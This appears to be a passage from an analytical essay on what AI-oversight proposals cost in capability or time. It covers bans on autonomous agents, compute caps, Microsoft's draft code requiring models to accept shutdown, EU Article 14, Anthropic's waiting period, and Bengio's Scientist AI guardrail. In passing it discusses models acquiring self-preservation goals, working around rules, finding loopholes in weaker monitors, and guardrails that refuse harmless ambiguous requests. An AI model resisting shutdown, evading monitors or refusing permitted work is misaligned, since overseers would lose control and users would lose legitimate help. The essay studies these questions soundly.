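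The cost a proposal would impose can usually be identified by whether its wording calls for a change to the weights, the agent loop, the gates, the scope or the timing. Changing the weights can bring a training tax, and changing the loop, gates or scope can bring an architectural cost. A delay brings what Leike called a time-to-deployment tax, even if the system performs just as well once people can use it.

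### What the proposals ask for

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue that risks to people grow as they hand over more control to an AI agent. Their scale of autonomy starts with a model that has no influence on what a program does next and ends with one that writes and runs new code. They favor systems that leave people some control.

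In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, objects to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would cap the computing power used to train and run a model, hold developers strictly liable for harm from the riskiest systems, and apply stricter safety rules to systems with more of those properties.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, calls his goal "humanist superintelligence", which Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* describes as subordinate and controllable. Briefly's *Microsoft's superintelligence plan puts people first* reports that he rules out giving it total autonomy or the ability to improve itself or set its own goals. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct in September 2026. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more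 control over AI development*, describes it as principles for model behavior that ban certain actions. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the code would require models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes being able to stop a system and override its output.

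*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, outlines possible US legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The speed limits include a 60- to 90-day wait before a company uses a new frontier model in its own AI research.

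The computer scientist Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop Scientist AI. *Introducing LawZero* describes it as a system with no goals or memory that estimates how likely statements are to be true. People could question it directly or use it to check whether another AI's proposed action is likely to cause harm. Bengio has since begun designing an agent based on the same predictor.

| Proposal | Weights | Loop | Gates | Scope | Timing | Main cost |
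|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fully autonomous agents | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Architectural |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Possibly | Both |
| Humanist superintelligence | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Yes | No | Both |
| Microsoft's draft code | Yes | No | No | No | No | Training tax |
| Article 14 | No | No | Yes | No | No | Architectural |
| Wait before research use | No | No | No | Temporarily | Yes | Delay |
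| Scientist AI replacing an agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Both |
| Scientist AI checking another model | No | No | Yes | No | No | Architectural |
| Scientist AI as an agent | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Both |

### Limits on existing models

The effect of Mitchell and colleagues' proposal on today's coding assistants depends on which agents regulators ban. Claude Code writes and runs new code whenever it repairs a program and tests the result, which puts it at the top of their scale. But they are mainly worried about agents that do this outside limits people set in advance. If the ban covered only those agents, an assistant in a sandbox with a gate would comply, and a company that already works this way would lose almost nothing. If it covered every agent that runs its own code, a person would have to step in at several points during the four-turn repair described earlier. The company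 could keep the same weights in either case.

Article 14 requires that people be able to step in on most systems, but they don't have to approve each action. If nobody steps in, the system completes the same tasks as before. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exemptions for police and border authorities. In Yan's study, people refused about 6% of the actions that a task required. If each of two reviewers independently rejected 6% of correct matches, the system would lose about 12% of them. The real figure could be much higher or lower, because checking faces is a different job from supervising an assistant.

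Aguirre suggests starting with limits of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. The limit on running is a budget, so it is part of the deployment architecture. The limit on training affects the weights, but it isn't strictly a training tax, because the loss comes from never training a larger model rather than from safety training. For users, the effect is much like that of a large training tax, since no change to the deployment can supply the missing ability.

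### Limits that depend on training

Suleyman's conditions would require quite different changes to AI systems. Most current products would already satisfy a ban on total autonomy, because their users can stop them. A developer could prevent self-improvement by narrowing the system's scope, so that it can't reach its own weights, its training code or the computers that train it. Removing the ability to self-improve from the weights would probably be much more damaging, because a model that couldn't improve AI software would likely be bad at writing other complex software too. Keeping a system from setting its own goals depends mainly on training, because a gate can block an action that serves an unwanted goal but can't remove the goal from the model.

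Microsoft's draft code relies almost entirely on training. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) quotes Suleyman calling it "a constitution of sorts" for future models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page document is meant to guide model development from 2027. The code calls for a model that doesn't resist its off switch, although a developer can build a switch that works whatever the model does. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training when the code was published, so its alignment tax hasn't been measured.

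The requirement to fail a task rather than work around the rules could also make models fail more tasks when gates wrongly block an action. Some wrong blocks are tolerable in Anthropic's auto mode because Claude usually finds another route. At the 0.4% error rate described earlier, a model that gave up after any block would fail more than half of all 200-action tasks, far more than a model that could distinguish a permitted alternative from a way around the rules. Microsoft should therefore test its trained models behind realistic gates, since a test without gates would not reveal these failures.

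### A wait before a model can help build the next one

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of Amodei's waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait does not change the model's weights. It is better described as a "time-to-deployment tax" than as a narrow scope that expires after two weeks, because the company loses only time and gets full use of the model later.

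Making researchers wait to use a new model delays their work by less than the length of the wait. Suppose the new model would make research 20% faster than the old one. During a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model do what would have taken 50 days with the new one, so they lose 10 days. The loss recurs with each new model and is larger when the new model is much better at research than the last.

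Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the total effect with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. They explain that the delay is modest because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The figures depend on speculative assumptions about how AI will speed up its own development, but this explanation doesn't.

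In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls Anthropic's commitment to a 14-day wait per generation inadequate, even if six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from dangerous capabilities. Six such waits would total 84 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

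*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Besides the delay, the alignment work could impose a training tax by lowering the model's performance, or a negative tax by raising it. The testing and audits in Amodei's plan would also take time before release, but they would lower a model's performance only if they led to more safety training or more restricted deployment.

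### How Scientist AI works

Current models first learn to imitate human text, and then to give answers that people reward. Bengio argues that both stages can produce goals nobody chose, such as self-preservation. His alternative, Scientist AI, uses similar data and neural networks but a different training objective.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a process with three stages. First, software rewrites most of the training text as reports of what somebody said, so "The Earth is flat" becomes "this author wrote that the Earth is flat". It puts proved theorems, program outputs and direct measurements in a separate form reserved for facts. Next, a neural network learns to estimate the probability of any statement, including claims that the data neither confirms nor refutes. The target is the Bayesian posterior, which is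 what an ideal reasoner would believe after updating its prior beliefs on all the data. Finally, ordinary code passes questions to the network and releases or withholds its answers.

Training rewards the predictor only for explaining a fixed set of past data. Developers must not favor one version of the predictor over another because of what happens, or what they expect to happen, when people act on its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. It is stricter than MONA, in which an overseer approves actions based on how useful they are likely to be later.

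They then derive a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

When randomly initialized predictors are grouped so that each group has about the same training loss, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

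Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which are very unlikely to arise at random. They expect *C* to stay small because nothing in the training rewards such errors. They don't measure either number, and they give only a list of requirements for the software that rewrites the data. Their argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor, not misuse, honest mistakes, prompt injection or agents built on top of the predictor.

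### Replacing an agent with a predictor

A company that replaced its coding agent with this predictor would incur both the architectural safety cost and the alignment tax. LawZero describes agency as a combination of affordances (the things a system is able to do), goal-directedness and intelligence, and it wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. Limits on affordances are architectural, whereas a lack of goals has to come from training.

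The predictor could estimate whether a patch would pass the tests, but it wouldn't edit the file or run the tests. Unless a person or other software did that, the predictor would complete none of the 100 tasks in the earlier two-by-two table. To work out how much of this loss belongs to each of the two costs, researchers would also need to test a conventional model that can only answer questions and a Scientist AI in an unrestricted agent loop.

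LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". This is true of the training target, because the predictor that best fits the objective is both accurate and indifferent to the consequences of its answers. But a Scientist AI might still be less capable than a conventional model trained with the same computing power. Bengio and colleagues' accuracy results describe what happens as data and computing grow without limit, and they write that competitive performance depends on further assumptions.

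In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Bengio predicted what amounts to a negative tax. He expects the model to reason better because it has to break its arguments into statements and check that they are consistent, and to cope better with unfamiliar situations because it looks for causes. The host, Rob Wiblin, replied that companies would be investing more in the idea if it made models more capable. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that companies were too busy competing to consider a different method. His explanation is plausible, but there is no evidence yet of a negative tax.

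LawZero plans to train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with conventional models of the same size trained on the same data, which would come close to measuring the training tax directly. It also plans to fine-tune existing models, but those results will be harder to interpret. Bengio said that most of the open models his team tried lost benchmark points after a little fine-tuning on anything, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. A lower score might then reflect the loss of that fit rather than a loss of ability. Fine-tuning another copy on ordinary data for equally long would help to separate these two effects. The loss of benchmark fit could also have inflated some of the training taxes reported earlier.

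### The same predictor as a gate

When Scientist AI acts as a guardrail that checks another model's actions, it leaves that model's weights unchanged, so there is no training tax. Its cost is the legitimate actions it blocks and the time and computing it uses.

In the July safety case, how much the guardrail blocks depends on a threshold, α. The guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer. It converts both to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by α or more. Raising the risk from 1% to 2% increases the log-odds by about 0.70, and raising it from 0.01% to 0.02% increases them by about 0.69. With α set at 0.5, the guardrail would block both answers, although the first adds a hundred times as much risk as the second.

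The design limits this problem by ignoring changes below a minimum probability, but somebody has to choose that minimum. If it is too low, the guardrail may block a lot of harmless work. Uncertainty would also lead to more blocks. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that if a statement about harm has several interpretations, the predictor will be less certain and the system will probably reject the request. He regards this caution as a strength, but it also means the system will reject some harmless requests because they are ambiguous.

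The safety case also depends on the assumption that withholding an answer is the safe choice, but stopping an agent may itself do damage. A guardrail that halts an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the data in two incomplete copies. Bengio and colleagues recognize that agents need a cautious default action, which developers would have to design for each kind of work.

Wiblin suggested that a guardrail as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing cost, since the developer has to build two models. Bengio agreed, and added that monitoring the agent with a conventional model of the same size would double the cost too. A guardrail might need less computing because it specializes in predicting harm, but a smaller one could give a clever agent more opportunities to find a loophole.

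### Will it arrive too late?

Wiblin reports in a summary of the interview that critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice. They also worry that leading models are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may come too late to matter. The mathematical guarantees require training from scratch, which Bengio expects to cost billions of dollars for a full-scale model. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by April and hoped to get hundreds of millions with government help. These development costs don't affect how well the finished system performs, but they could prevent anyone from finishing it.

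Bengio's answer is to release simpler versions first. LawZero could produce a guardrail fairly quickly by fine-tuning an open model, although this version would lack the guarantees. Companies could add it to their existing agents without replacing them. This is a good answer for the guardrail, but tests would have to show that it works, as with any other classifier.

That reply is weaker for the agent, which Bengio said "might take more years than months". The agent would choose actions by using the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal. This would restore the loop and remove much of the architectural cost, but the agent would have to compete with whatever conventional models exist by then. Even the 60-day waits in Gould and Bostock's estimate would give LawZero only about four more months.

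*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* makes a more basic objection, that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as agents. This calls into question what a company would get in return for the two costs.

### Which experiments are relevant

Seven of the nine rows in the table above involve some architectural cost, but only three involve no other cost. Limits on models that already exist, such as Article 14 or a guardrail around someone else's agent, mostly impose the architectural cost.

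Benchmark losses from preference tuning are therefore no evidence against such limits. InstructGPT's lower translation scores don't show how much a stop button would reduce performance, and neither do the 31 points that a reasoning model lost after training on flat refusals. The relevant experiments keep the weights fixed, and their results range from a loss of about 30 points with plain information-flow control to almost none with PRUDENTIA and GPT-5. The loss from a law that requires "human oversight" without further detail could fall anywhere in that range.

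The claim fails for Microsoft's code, for a ban on systems that set their own goals, and for Scientist AI as a replacement for agents. The training experiments are relevant to these proposals, though few trained for the behavior in question. Tice and colleagues trained models on stories about well-behaved AI, which lowered average capability scores by two to four points. This is the closest match to a rule about accepting shutdown. The much larger loss from training flat refusals is a poor predictor of the loss from a code that Microsoft could teach in many ways.

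### Rivals who ignore the limits

A company that accepts a limit may lose business to one that doesn't. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a company that put safety first might hold back a dangerous model, fall out of the race and become irrelevant. According to Fortune (2026), he also said that OpenAI and Anthropic believe they have to stay at the frontier to do any good. Amodei makes a similar argument about countries. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns that authoritarian powers may end up controlling the technology if others don't build it, and rejects a complete pause partly for this reason.

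A law can remove much of the disadvantage within a market. Article 14 applies to any provider that sells a high-risk system in the European Union, wherever the provider is based, so competitors there face the same requirement. But it does not govern how a laboratory elsewhere uses its own models. To cover such use, Bengio proposes a treaty with technical checks that would work even between countries that distrust each other. He acknowledges that the methods for these checks need more research.

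Amodei argues that competition can also spread good practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his company, and the approach probably works best for practices that are easy to copy.

The strength of the objection depends on how much a rival gains. By the rough estimate in the previous section, dropping manual approvals might increase a company's software releases by about 5%. Many customers would accept slightly fewer releases for a more reliable product, and Bengio expects banks and armed forces to be among the first. A company also risks little by trying an approval rule, because it can quickly remove the rule if its rivals don't follow.

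A company that gets ahead in AI research can use its better model to build the next one. Amodei considers even six weeks a substantial delay because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Voluntary limits on AI research are therefore likely to stay short unless the main competitors accept them together.

### Weights that anyone can download

Anyone who runs a downloaded model controls its deployment architecture. They can remove the approval prompts, connect any tools and let the agent run without supervision. Restraint learned in training stays in the weights, but further training can weaken it. Bengio admits that somebody could also remove the guardrail from a Scientist AI.

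One reply is that governments can regulate the organization that uses a model. The AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign people to oversee them, and a hospital can't avoid this duty by choosing an open model. The owners of important systems can also add their own checks. If a bank requires two employees to approve every large transfer, that rule applies whichever model initiated the transfer and whatever safeguards someone removed from it. The bank's customers, including those who never use AI, then bear some of the architectural cost.

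Aguirre's cap on training would apply before the weights exist. Very large training runs need so much specialized hardware that governments could plausibly find and stop them, which would keep the most capable models from being released for download. But nobody could use those models, even under strict supervision. The cap also wouldn't affect models that people have already downloaded. If a criminal runs one of those on private hardware, the main protection is the security of the systems they try to attack.
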